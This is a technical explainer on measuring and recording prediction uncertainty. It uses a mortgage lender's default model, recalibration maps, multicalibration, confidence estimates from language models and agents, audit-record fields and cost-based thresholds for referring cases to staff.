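A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the stated probability. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first two points are above it, because the stated probabilities were too low, and the third is below it. Real models give many different probabilities, so the lender first has to group them into ranges, called bins. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases are in each bin, so the lender should print the counts beside the points.

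Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b-p_b\rvert,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, $p_b$ is its average stated probability and $o_b$ its observed rate. For the 1,000 loans,

$$0.6\times 0.01+0.3\times 0.06+0.1\times 0.10=0.034.$$

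The stated probabilities are therefore off by 3.4 percentage points on average. None of these errors changes a lending decision, because the stated and observed rates are always on the same side of the 17% limit. If a model instead assigned a 16% risk to 200 borrowers whose true risk was 18%, and the correct risk to everyone else, its ECE would be much lower, but the lender would approve 200 loans that it should refuse. The lender should therefore check calibration near its limit separately.

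Scoring rules take a different approach and give each prediction a penalty once its outcome is known. For a stated default probability $p$, and $y=1$ for a default or $y=0$ for repayment, the two most common are

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-y)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

If the applicant with a 14% risk repays, her Brier score is 0.02 and her log loss is 0.15. If she defaults, they are 0.74 and 1.97. Both measures are "proper", which means that stating the true probability gives the lowest average score. If 14% of such borrowers default, stating 14% gives an average Brier score of 0.120, while stating 5% gives 0.129.

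The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but log loss is infinite if the model predicted a 0% chance of default and the borrower defaulted. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, prefer the Brier score for this reason. A lender that wants to discourage claims of certainty could reasonably prefer log loss.

Unlike ECE, both rules also reward a model for separating good risks from bad ones. The 1,000 loans have an average Brier score of 0.119. Replacing the three stated probabilities with the observed default rates would lower it only to 0.117. Predicting the overall default rate of 16.4% for every loan would reduce the ECE to zero but worsen the Brier score to 0.137. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports a similar result from a comparison of 21 models, in which a "model" that always predicted the average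 ranked best on a measure similar to ECE.

The lender should therefore choose between maps by Brier score or log loss. Berta and colleagues justify this by proving that a map that receives only the model's output cannot make the model better at separating borrowers, so if the average penalty falls, calibration must have improved. If the map discards useful distinctions, as the 16.4% rule does, the penalty reflects that too. The reliability diagram is still useful for finding where the errors are.

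### How bins and small samples distort the error

Grouping the same 1,000 loans into two bins instead of three, one for probabilities below 10% and one for the rest, lowers the ECE from 0.034 to 0.014. The model predicted 18 too few defaults among the loans given a 20% probability and 10 too many among those given 60%, and these errors partly cancel when the loans share a bin. An ECE reported without its bins is therefore hard to interpret, and a provider could choose the bins that make its model look best.

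Chance also affects the result. If the lender states 10% for 400 loans and the figure is exactly right, it should expect 40 defaults, give or take 6:

$$\sqrt{400\times 0.1\times 0.9}=6$$

A count of 50 would be unremarkable. To reduce this margin to half a percentage point, the lender would need 3,600 such loans.

ECE counts this noise as error because it uses the absolute size of each gap. With all 400 loans in one bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.012. If the stated probabilities vary slightly around 10%, the lender could instead divide the loans into ten bins of 40, which would raise the average ECE to about 0.037. That is higher than the 0.034 of the model whose errors were real.

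*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the size of this overestimate can differ between models, so even a comparison on the same test data can mislead. The paper corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often, while the corrected figure can be slightly negative. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that bins with equal numbers of cases distort the result less than bins of equal width. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a way to report a margin of error for a version of ECE based on squared gaps.

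Other measures don't use bins. One of them, the estimated cumulative calibration error, sorts the loans by stated probability and finds the consecutive run with the largest difference between actual and expected defaults. In the example, this run is roughly the first 900 loans, which had 114 defaults instead of the expected 90. Dividing the difference of 24 by all 1,000 loans gives an error of 0.024.

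Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, explain how to compare this error with chance. The standard deviation of the total number of defaults, if the stated probabilities are right, is about 10, so the difference of 24 is 2.4 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated model scores about 1.6 on average, because the method searches for the worst stretch. The 1,000 loans are therefore only moderate evidence of miscalibration, which the ECE of 0.034 alone would not have revealed. (Smoothed ECE, another alternative, averages over neighbouring predictions instead of dividing them into bins.)

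### How well calibrated are current models?

The idea that modern models are badly overconfident comes largely from Guo and colleagues. In 2017 they reported that the image and text classification networks of the time typically had an ECE of 4% to 10%, although a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated. In the most striking case, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also outperformed more flexible calibration maps on the image tasks and became a standard choice.

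We can infer little from these results about a current model for mortgage applications. Berta and colleagues compared recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, including 314 with recent models for tabular data and two possible outcomes. The best method improved the average Brier score of these models by only 0.0025. For image classifiers with two outcomes, the best method improved it by 0.035, about 14 times as much. The gain on tabular data varied widely in size between datasets, but its direction was fairly consistent. The three best methods each beat more than 70% of their competitors on average, while leaving the model unchanged beat fewer than half.

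Across tabular and image data with two outcomes, the best methods were smooth formulas with two or three constants, including Platt scaling and beta calibration. Some programs apply Platt's formula to the raw probability instead of the score $z$. On the recent tabular models, this achieved only a fifth of the improvement that using $z$ did. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of these models more than Platt scaling did, but their average log loss was worse than with no calibration. A likely reason is that isotonic regression can output probabilities of 0% and 100%.

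Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five calibration methods on 21 models for tabular data, from simple statistical formulas to recent neural networks. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14% on average, and beta calibration reduced it by almost as much. Platt scaling helped in only half of the cases. The effects varied widely between models, and three of the strongest (TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine) ranked higher without recalibration than with it.

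Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each recalibrated model was also trained on fewer examples, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Berta and colleagues compared the same finished model before and after recalibration, which isolates the effect of the map. Both results matter to the lender, because loans it sets aside for calibration can't be used for training. It should include "no map" among the options, unless it has deliberately distorted its scores by class weighting.

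### Calibration within groups

Calibration, like coverage, can be right overall and wrong for a group. For example, a lender might approve 1,000 loans with a stated default probability of 14%, of which 140 default. Of the 800 salaried borrowers, 96 default (12%), and of the 200 self-employed borrowers, 44 default (22%). The expected number for the self-employed was 28, give or take 5, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender is approving self-employed borrowers whose average risk is above its limit.

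Before release, the lender should run this test for groups chosen in advance and allow for the number of tests. If it checks 20 groups at five probability levels each, about five of the 100 results will be more than two standard deviations off by chance alone.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, at every level of stated probability, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups. The original method searches for a group and a range of probabilities where the model is wrong by more than a set tolerance, then shifts those predictions by the size of the error. In the example, it would raise the predictions for the self-employed borrowers from 14% to 22%. The borrowers left at 14% would then all be salaried,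 so the next step would lower their predictions to 12%. Correcting one group can create errors in another that shares some of its members, so the search continues until no error exceeds the tolerance.

Multicalibration can require a lot of data. According to Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, the number of cases needed to guarantee the result on new data typically grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many. More recent theory suggests that tightening the tolerance increases the data needed more than adding groups does. The bound in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) rises about eightfold or more when a small tolerance is halved, but going from 10 groups to 100 only doubles one part of it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves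 that in the worst case every method needs a minimum amount of data that depends on the tolerance, even with few groups.

Hansen and colleagues also tested whether multicalibration was worth the extra work, running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, including credit defaults and American mortgage applications, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, because ordinary training had already calibrated them well within groups. The algorithms helped more with models that started out poorly calibrated, and with large image and language models. They were also sensitive to their settings, and Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well with much less computation.

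Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report better results for their own algorithm, which doesn't need a list of groups. It trains decision trees on each case's features and the model's prediction to find the regions where the prediction is wrong. It repeats this until the log loss on held-back data stops improving, and leaves the model unchanged if the first round doesn't help. In live tests at Meta, the algorithm significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform with more than 120 models, it improved log loss for 89% of them and ECE for 86%.

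These are a company's results on its own systems, which probably have far more data than a mortgage lender. The comparison with Platt scaling also favours the new algorithm because it uses the features of each case as well as the score. Some of the improvement in log loss may therefore come from better prediction rather than better calibration. For the lender, the evidence supports testing calibration within groups first, and using multicalibration only if a simple map leaves large errors in groups with enough past defaults.

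A lender can't run the group test if it doesn't record the relevant characteristic, such as ethnicity. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) predicts the missing characteristic from other data. Correcting the model for the predicted groups lowers the maximum possible error in the real groups, and the lender can calculate that maximum. The maximum is more useful when the lender can predict group membership accurately.

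### Freezing the map

A recalibration map is valid only for the model whose scores it was fitted to. Suppose the lender retrains its network without class weighting and forgets to remove the old map. The new network gives the self-employed applicant a score of −1.8, which already corresponds to a default probability of 14%, the correct value. The old map still subtracts 1 from the score, so her file shows 6%. The lender should therefore release the model and its map together under one version number, and repeat the tests whenever it changes either.

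The frozen version should include the map's constants (here $a=1$ and $b=-1$) or, for isotonic regression, the full list of steps. With these and the raw score, an auditor can recompute the 14% without access to the network. The lender should also keep the dates and numbers of the loans used for fitting and testing, the groups it tested and the results, including the failures. If it adjusts the map after seeing the test results, it needs fresh loans for the next test.

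## Uncertainty estimates for language models and agents

The default model returns one score per application, which the lender can calibrate against past loans. Suppose the lender also uses a language model to read the applicant's tax returns, bank statements and letters, and to recommend approving the loan, referring it to a loan officer or rejecting it. This recommendation has no single obvious probability. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can express the same decision in many ways, so the probability of one text is not the probability of the decision. The model's supplier may also withhold the token probabilities. Researchers use several substitutes for the decision's probability, which measure different things.

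### Token probabilities

At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. The probability of a whole text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_t P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If a model writes "Approve" with probability 40%, "Approve the loan" with 20% and "I recommend approval" with 10%, and never approves in any other words, it approves in 70% of runs, although no single text has a probability above 40%. The problem is worse for long texts, since fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 0.5%, however sound the explanation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that a measure based on text probability can seem to detect errors merely because the measure and the error rate both depend on length.

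The lender could ask for a one-word answer and compare the probabilities of the three words. That works less well with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Once the reasoning has ended with "so she meets the policy", the word "approve" may have a probability of 99%, even if a second run would have ended with "refer". Often the lender can't use this method at all. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most frontier models used as agents don't consistently provide token probabilities.

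Token probabilities also measure how likely the text is, rather than whether it is true. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a model calibrated to its training text must still make up some facts of the kind that appear only once in that text.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Without access to token probabilities, the lender can run the same prompt several times and count the decisions. In ten runs on the self-employed applicant's file, the model approves seven times, refers twice and rejects once. The entropy formula used earlier for two outcomes extends to three:

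$$H=-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.2\log_2 0.2-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 1.16\text{ bits}.$$

The result would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 1.58 if the model chose the three decisions equally often.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same calculation to free text. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. To decide whether two answers mean the same, it typically asks another model whether each implies the other. The result depends heavily on this grouping rule. If all ten texts in the example have different wordings, and three of the seven approvals are subject to a survey, the same texts can give any of these values:

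| Grouping rule | Size of groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | Ten groups of 1 | 3.32 bits |
| Approve, approve after survey, refer, reject | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 bits |
| Approve, refer, reject | 7, 2, 1 | 1.16 bits |
| Approve, don't approve | 7, 3 | 0.88 bits |

Lin and colleagues add that grouping actions is harder than grouping sentences, because two actions are equivalent only if they have the same consequences for the task.

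Sampling settings also change the entropy. The most important is the temperature, which works like the constant in temperature scaling but applies to each token as the model writes. If the decision depends on one token with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy falls to 0.51 bits, although the model has no new information about the applicant. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers, and their agreement is not evidence of certainty.

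With only ten samples, the 70% figure also has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A model that approves in 90% of runs has a 35% chance of approving in all ten, in which case the file will show an entropy of zero.

More samples would fix that, but they would not fix errors that every run repeats. If the applicant's tax return lists her revenue of $140,000 above her profit of $74,000, the model may mistake the revenue for her income every time. Even if all hundred runs approved her application, they would all be making the same mistake.

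Using models from several companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents. The models tended to get the same questions wrong, with an average error correlation of 0.43 between companies. Of the questions that at least one model missed, 47% were missed by four or more. Provisional regrading reduced these figures to 0.21 and 14%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the errors were positively correlated under both gradings.

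The lender therefore shouldn't record "seven of ten" as a 70% probability that approval is right. To estimate that probability, it needs to check how often past recommendations with the same level of agreement were correct, as with any other raw score.

### Confidence that the model states

It is cheaper to ask the model how likely its recommendation is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any language model and adds only a few tokens. But the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Verbal answers such as "fairly confident" have the further problem that nobody has agreed which frequency they stand for. (How readers react to such hedges is a question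 for experiments.)

The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the model reasons, which estimates how likely it is to solve this kind of problem, from confidence stated after it answers, which estimates how likely that particular answer is to be correct. A file could contain both 60% and 95% for the same recommendation without contradiction, provided the labels show which is which.

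### Trained predictors and filtered claims

The lender can train a second model to predict whether the language model's answer is correct, instead of relying on the language model's own account. Training requires past answers that people have marked right or wrong, plus features of each answer, such as token probabilities, length or the language model's internal activity. The change in confidence during reasoning could be another feature. *STEP* (2026) reports that, across four datasets and two models, confidence rose towards certainty over the reasoning steps when the final answer was correct, and levelled off lower when it was wrong. Tracking this change requires generating only one full answer, whereas semantic entropy requires several. The second model is an ordinary classifier, so the lender can calibrate and test it like its loan-default model. The lender must retest it whenever the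 supplier changes the language model.

Longer texts need something finer than one number. The lender's model also writes a summary of each file, in which nine claims may be right and the tenth invented. Conformal filtering removes doubtful claims:

1. Staff split 99 past summaries into separate claims and mark each one true or false.
2. The software gives every claim a score from 0 to 1, for example the share of repeated samples that also contain it.
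3. For each summary, the lender notes the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there was none.
4. It takes the 90th smallest of these 99 values, say 0.80.
5. In new summaries, it keeps only the claims that score above 0.80.

If a new summary is exchangeable with the 99, there is at least a 90% probability that it will contain no false claim after filtering. The proof uses the same ranking argument as for house prices, and the guarantee again holds on average over many summaries.

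The filter protects against false claims but can delete important true ones. "She has earned about $74,000 a year since 2021" might score 0.93 and "her largest client has given notice" only 0.72. The filter then deletes the second claim even if both are true, and the officer reads a summary that contains nothing false but badly misleads him. The lender should therefore store the unfiltered text with its scores.

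### How well calibrated are current models?

Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although later training on human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable. Recent measurements of calibration differ widely between models and tasks.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question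 (0.105). Five models did worse than calibrated guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point: its score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

These Brier scores depend on how often a model answers correctly as well as on its calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 shared the best score although it was underconfident in all four categories of question.

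*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors on mathematical proofs of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The other models had larger errors and tended to be most overconfident when their confidence was highest, which is when a lender would be tempted to skip the human check.

Sánchez's documents are closer to a mortgage file. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers (41 questions, three runs each). Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. For its answers in the same confidence range, confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% were right. With irrelevant documents added, its average confidence in that range was 93.5% and 88.9% of the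 answers were right.

Sánchez works for a company in this field, and there were only 41 questions. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Across all six companies' models, 72% of the wrong answers in the cluttered folder came with a confidence of 80% or more, but provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Even at the lower figure, a rule such as "review everything below 80%" would miss about half the errors.

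A model's confidence may also be least useful when people disagree with the model, which is when they most need it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that in trivia tournaments with somewhat older models, the models' confidence was close to useless for picking the right answer in these cases.

### Training for honest confidence

One source of overconfidence is how developers train reasoning models. They usually reward a model for each correct final answer but not for expressing doubt. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident.

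Developers can make the reward depend on the stated confidence as well, for example by subtracting the Brier score, so that the model earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) applies a reward of this general kind after the model has finished reasoning. It reports that the trained model became uncertain where it had been confidently wrong, without losing accuracy.

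Even after such calibration training, a model's stated confidence can do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* finds that the stated values cluster on the same few figures for both. A low calibration error doesn't rule this out, because a model can achieve one by always stating its overall accuracy, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead trains a component to output the probability directly rather than as text. It reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compared on mathematics and code, but these results come from the paper that introduced the method, and mortgage files are a different task.

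### What an agent can be uncertain about

An agent is a language model that works in several steps, using tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. The lender's agent might collect missing documents, query a credit bureau, order a survey and draft the decision. One confidence figure for all this would mix at least three kinds of doubt:

- Facts: is the applicant's income $74,000? Another document may settle it.
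- The effect of an action: did the survey order go through, and is the credit bureau's reply up to date? The agent has to check the result.
- The plan: should it order the survey before or after asking for bank statements? Either order may be fine.

Oh and colleagues point out that an agent may be highly uncertain about its next step because it doesn't know what to do or because several actions are equally good, in which case the uncertainty can be harmless. The uncertainty estimate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. They also tested whether an agent's token probabilities could describe the uncertainty in other people's messages. In simulated customer-service conversations, the agent's estimates differed markedly from those of the model that played the customer.

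The same probability of error can also call for different responses. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose each error has a 5% chance of happening and a check costs $10. If the misdirected email would cost $2,000, checking the address avoids an average loss of $100, well above the price of the check. If opening the wrong file would waste $1 of computing, checking avoids an average loss of only five cents. An audit entry that records only "95% confident" therefore doesn't show whether the agent should have stopped to check.

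### Why step probabilities don't simply multiply

If a task takes ten steps, each succeeds with a probability of 95%, and the steps are independent, then all of them succeed with a probability of

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

An agent that looks reliable at every step would therefore fail in 40% of cases. But the steps usually aren't independent, because each one uses the output of earlier ones. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents choose tools, distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, the researchers replace every wrong choice with the right one before the next step. In the other, the agent continues from its own choice, as it would in real use, so a mistake changes what it sees next.

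For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, Lin and colleagues give the joint probability as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the agent checks the applicant's income and then her debts, and both checks succeed if it has opened the right person's folder and fail otherwise. If each check has a 95% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is also 95%, because their outcomes are perfectly correlated ($\rho=1$). Treating them as independent would give 90.25%. For ten steps with a 95% chance of success each, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if all ten always fail together.

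Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact probability that every step succeeds if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Those conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, because fewer runs reach the later steps without an error.

Lin and colleagues measured the difference between predicted and actual rates of error-free runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program can judge every step. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 512 runs of up to 50 steps on 134 tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a prediction that 49% of runs would complete those steps without an error, but 62% did.

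Dependence made the product too low in that experiment, but overconfidence can easily make it too high. When the same researchers had a model answer chains of four questions, its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. If the lender's "95%" steps actually succeed 85% of the time, ten independent steps will all succeed in only 20% of cases.

The product also assumes that no error can be repaired, but agents in ALFWorld sometimes recovered. The first error typically came between a fifth and a third of the way through a run, at a step where the two models tested stated an average confidence of about 85%. In roughly six out of ten runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been. Fewer than one in ten ended in success, because correcting the damage had used up too many steps.

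Asking the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed avoids multiplication but introduces other errors. On 300 questions that required searching several articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time, and its forecasts were too high at every step. A smaller model's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but averaging over all steps largely hid these errors. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B gave failing runs higher forecasts than successful ones more often than not, and the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better. Oh and colleagues found that the usual estimates often predicted failure in customer-service tasks little better than chance.

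Some of this overconfidence arises when one step passes its result to the next. If the agent records "income: $74,000" without its uncertainty about the figure, later steps treat it as certain. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) warns that a later output can then look confident while resting on an earlier error. *LProp* (2026) adds that a later step needs the alternatives as well as a score to revise the conclusion. A record such as "$74,000, or $51,000 if the March payment was a one-off" gives both the agent and the auditor a specific alternative to check.

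### What the record needs, and what a rerun can show

Besides the fields that any prediction needs, an entry for a language model should contain:

- the full prompt, including the standing instructions and the documents supplied with it;
- the exact model version, the temperature and the other sampling settings;
- the number of samples and their complete texts, so that a reader can regroup them;
- the grouping rule, and the version of any model that applied it;
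- for stated confidence, the wording of the question and whether it came before or after the answer.

An agent's audit record needs these details for each step. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection of failed agent runs with full traces. Each trace includes the task instruction, the agent's configuration, and the input, output and tool interactions for every action. The runs in the part *ReCast* uses average 25 steps. Sánchez would also attach a "receipt" to each claim, a pointer to the exact evidence in a stored file that an outsider can open. A model can invent a citation, so the pointer helps only if somebody can check that the passage supports the claim.

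Even with all this, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the output exactly. Fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to 0 reduce the variation but don't always remove it. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition, which can vary with the other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last decimal place can change one word and everything after it. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model, and the credit bureau may now return different data. The lender therefore has to store the outputs and tool results.

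A rerun draws a new sample from the model, so its output may differ from the one on file. If the file shows seven approvals out of ten and the auditor's single run returns "refer", the results are consistent, since three of the original ten runs didn't approve either. A hundred reruns would be more informative. If only 35 of them approved, the original seven out of ten would be hard to attribute to chance, because a model with a 35% approval rate produces seven or more approvals in ten runs only about 3% of the time. The auditor should then check whether the model, prompt or settings differ from those in the file.

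## Choosing and writing the uncertainty fields of a record

Rerunning the model may not reproduce an old output, so the lender has to decide in advance which uncertainty estimates to store. The choice depends on the kind of output and on how later readers will use the record.

| Output | Use of the record | Estimate to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no risk | Comparison with a limit | Calibrated probability | The limit comes from gains and losses, and only a probability can be weighed against them |
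| Yes-or-no risk | Deciding whether to investigate further | Each ensemble member's probability | A reader can see whether another training run might have crossed the limit |
| Yes-or-no risk | Testing or refitting the calibration later | Raw score and the version of the recalibration map | An auditor can recompute the probability without the model |
| One of many labels | A short list for a person to choose from | Prediction set with its target level | The list is short for easy cases and long for hard ones |
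| One of many labels | Automatic processing, with doubtful cases going to staff | Calibrated probability of the top label | The referral rule needs the probability of an error |
| Amount | Comparison with a cap | Interval with each end calibrated separately | An ordinary 90% interval allows all the misses to be on the costly side |
| Amount | Testing coverage later | Both ends and the target level | The width alone does not show whether the true value was inside |
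| Generated text that ends in a decision | Accepting or referring the decision | Calibrated probability that it is right, plus the sampled texts | Agreement among samples is only a raw score |
| Generated text with many claims | Use as evidence | A score and a source passage for each claim | One overall figure cannot identify the doubtful claim |

If a record has several uses, the lender should store the most detailed estimate and derive the simpler ones from it. A reader can work out a prediction set from the probability and the cut-offs, but can't recover the probability from the set.

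### A complete entry for the mortgage application

In the entry below, the lender's main network supplies the default probability, and the five networks from the ensemble example run beside it only to measure disagreement. The sample sizes and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417, 5 October 2026, 10:42 | Establishing what the lender could have known |
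| Inputs | Form, credit report and house data, in a separate store | Rerunning the models on the same data |
| Raw score | 0.3100 | Recomputing the probability |
| Calibrated probability | 0.1418 for default within two years | Comparing the risk with the limit |
| Ensemble spread | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.35 | Seeing how far the result depends on one training run |
| Value and interval | $380,000; $340,000 to $425,000, target coverage 90% | Comparing the loan with the cap; testing coverage |
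| Method and version | Release 7: Platt scaling ($a=1$, $b=-1$); conformalized quantile regression | Interpreting both estimates |
| Calibration sets | 1,800 loans from 2018 to 2022; 99 house sales from January to March 2026 | Judging how precise and how recent the calibration was |
| Groups tested | Interval coverage: town houses 53 of 60, flats 57 of 62, rural houses not tested (7 sales). Defaults among 210 self-employed borrowers: 31 expected, 34 observed | Finding groups for which nobody checked the estimates |
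| Unusual input | No warning; software checked property type, location and income range | Judging whether the models suited this case |
| Thresholds in force | Policy 12: default probability below 1/6; loan at most 85% of value. Survey if the loan exceeds 85% of the interval's low end. Accounts check if any of the five networks gives 1/6 or more | Applying the rules of that day |
| Action triggered | Survey; accounts check | Checking that the software applied the rules |
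| Shown to the officer | "Default risk 14% (limit 17%). Value $380,000, 90% interval $340,000 to $425,000. Survey and accounts check needed." | Judging the officer on what he saw |
| Judgement before | 10:35: approve, default risk about 10% | Comparing his view with the model's |
| Judgement after | 10:51: approve if the survey gives at least $353,000 | Seeing what he changed |
| Override and reason | Accounts check waived: three years of tax returns on file show a profit of about $74,000 each year | Deciding whether the reason was good enough |
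| Outcome | Sale price: open. Default: open until two years after the loan starts | Testing the predictions |

The software should store probabilities unrounded. If it rounds them to whole percentages, a risk of 16.8% and the limit of 16.7% both appear as 17%, and the record doesn't show that the risk was above the limit. When the software records "no warning", it should also list the checks it ran, because a blank field could mean either that the house was ordinary or that no check ran. The difference matters for an unusual house, such as a converted windmill.

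Readers need the size of the calibration set to judge how far the interval's actual coverage might be from 90%. With 99 sales, long-run coverage could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%, so covering 53 of 60 town houses (88%) is no cause for concern. If house prices fell sharply in August, readers can see from the dates that the lender calibrated the interval before the fall. The method field shows that the interval was calibrated for both ends together, so more than 5% of prices may fall below $340,000.

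The officer never saw the five separate probabilities, so an auditor who finds the 0.35 in the file can't criticise him for ignoring it, only for waiving the accounts check that it triggered. His two judgements show that he would have approved the loan without the software, but that after seeing the interval he made approval depend on a survey value of at least $353,000, the lowest at which a $300,000 loan stays within the 85% cap.

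The survey came back a week later at $365,000, and he approved the loan the next day. The software adds both events as new records with the same application number. The sale price should follow within weeks and the default outcome after two years. The default outcome field needs a third option besides "default" and "no default", for borrowers who repay early or move their loan to another lender.

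### When to refer a case to a person

The thresholds in the entry decide which cases get extra attention. For some tasks the lender can calculate such a threshold from costs. Suppose a European lender's software reads each applicant's income from a tax return. An undetected misreading costs €2,000 on average, and a review by a member of staff costs €150. If the reviewer is always right, then accepting a reading that has a probability $p$ of being wrong costs $2{,}000p$ on average, and referring it costs 150. The lender should refer it if

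$$2{,}000\,p>150,\quad\text{that is, if } p>7.5\%.$$

Accepting a reading with a 5% chance of error costs €100 on average, less than the €150 review. With a 10% chance it costs €200, so the review saves €50. The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. If the software reports 5% for readings that are wrong 10% of the time, the lender accepts them without review and loses an average of €50 on each.

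Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get 3% of the referred cases wrong, and their errors also cost €2,000, a review really costs €150 + €60 = €210 and the threshold rises to 10.5%. A single error rate is too simple, though, because reviewers can fail in two ways. Let $m$ be the share of the software's errors that they miss, and $s$ the share of its correct readings that they wrongly change. Referral then pays if

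$$p>\frac{0.075+s}{1-m+s}.$$

If reviewers miss a share $m$ = 40% of the errors and wrongly change a share $s$ = 2% of the correct readings, the threshold is 0.095/0.62, or about 15%, twice the original figure. If they catch fewer than 7.5% of the errors, no reading is uncertain enough to justify a review. A lender can estimate $m$ and $s$ by giving reviewers some returns for which it already knows the correct income, mixed in with the rest.

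Staff time may also run out. If 80 readings are above the threshold and reviewers can handle only 50, they should take the 50 with the highest error probabilities. The software should mark the other 30 as "above threshold, no reviewer available", or an auditor will think that it failed to apply the rule. The entry should also include the threshold, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a change in the threshold for the same failure. If the cost of a review rises to €200, the threshold for perfect reviewers becomes 10%, and a reading with a 9% error probability that staff would have checked last month now goes through automatically.

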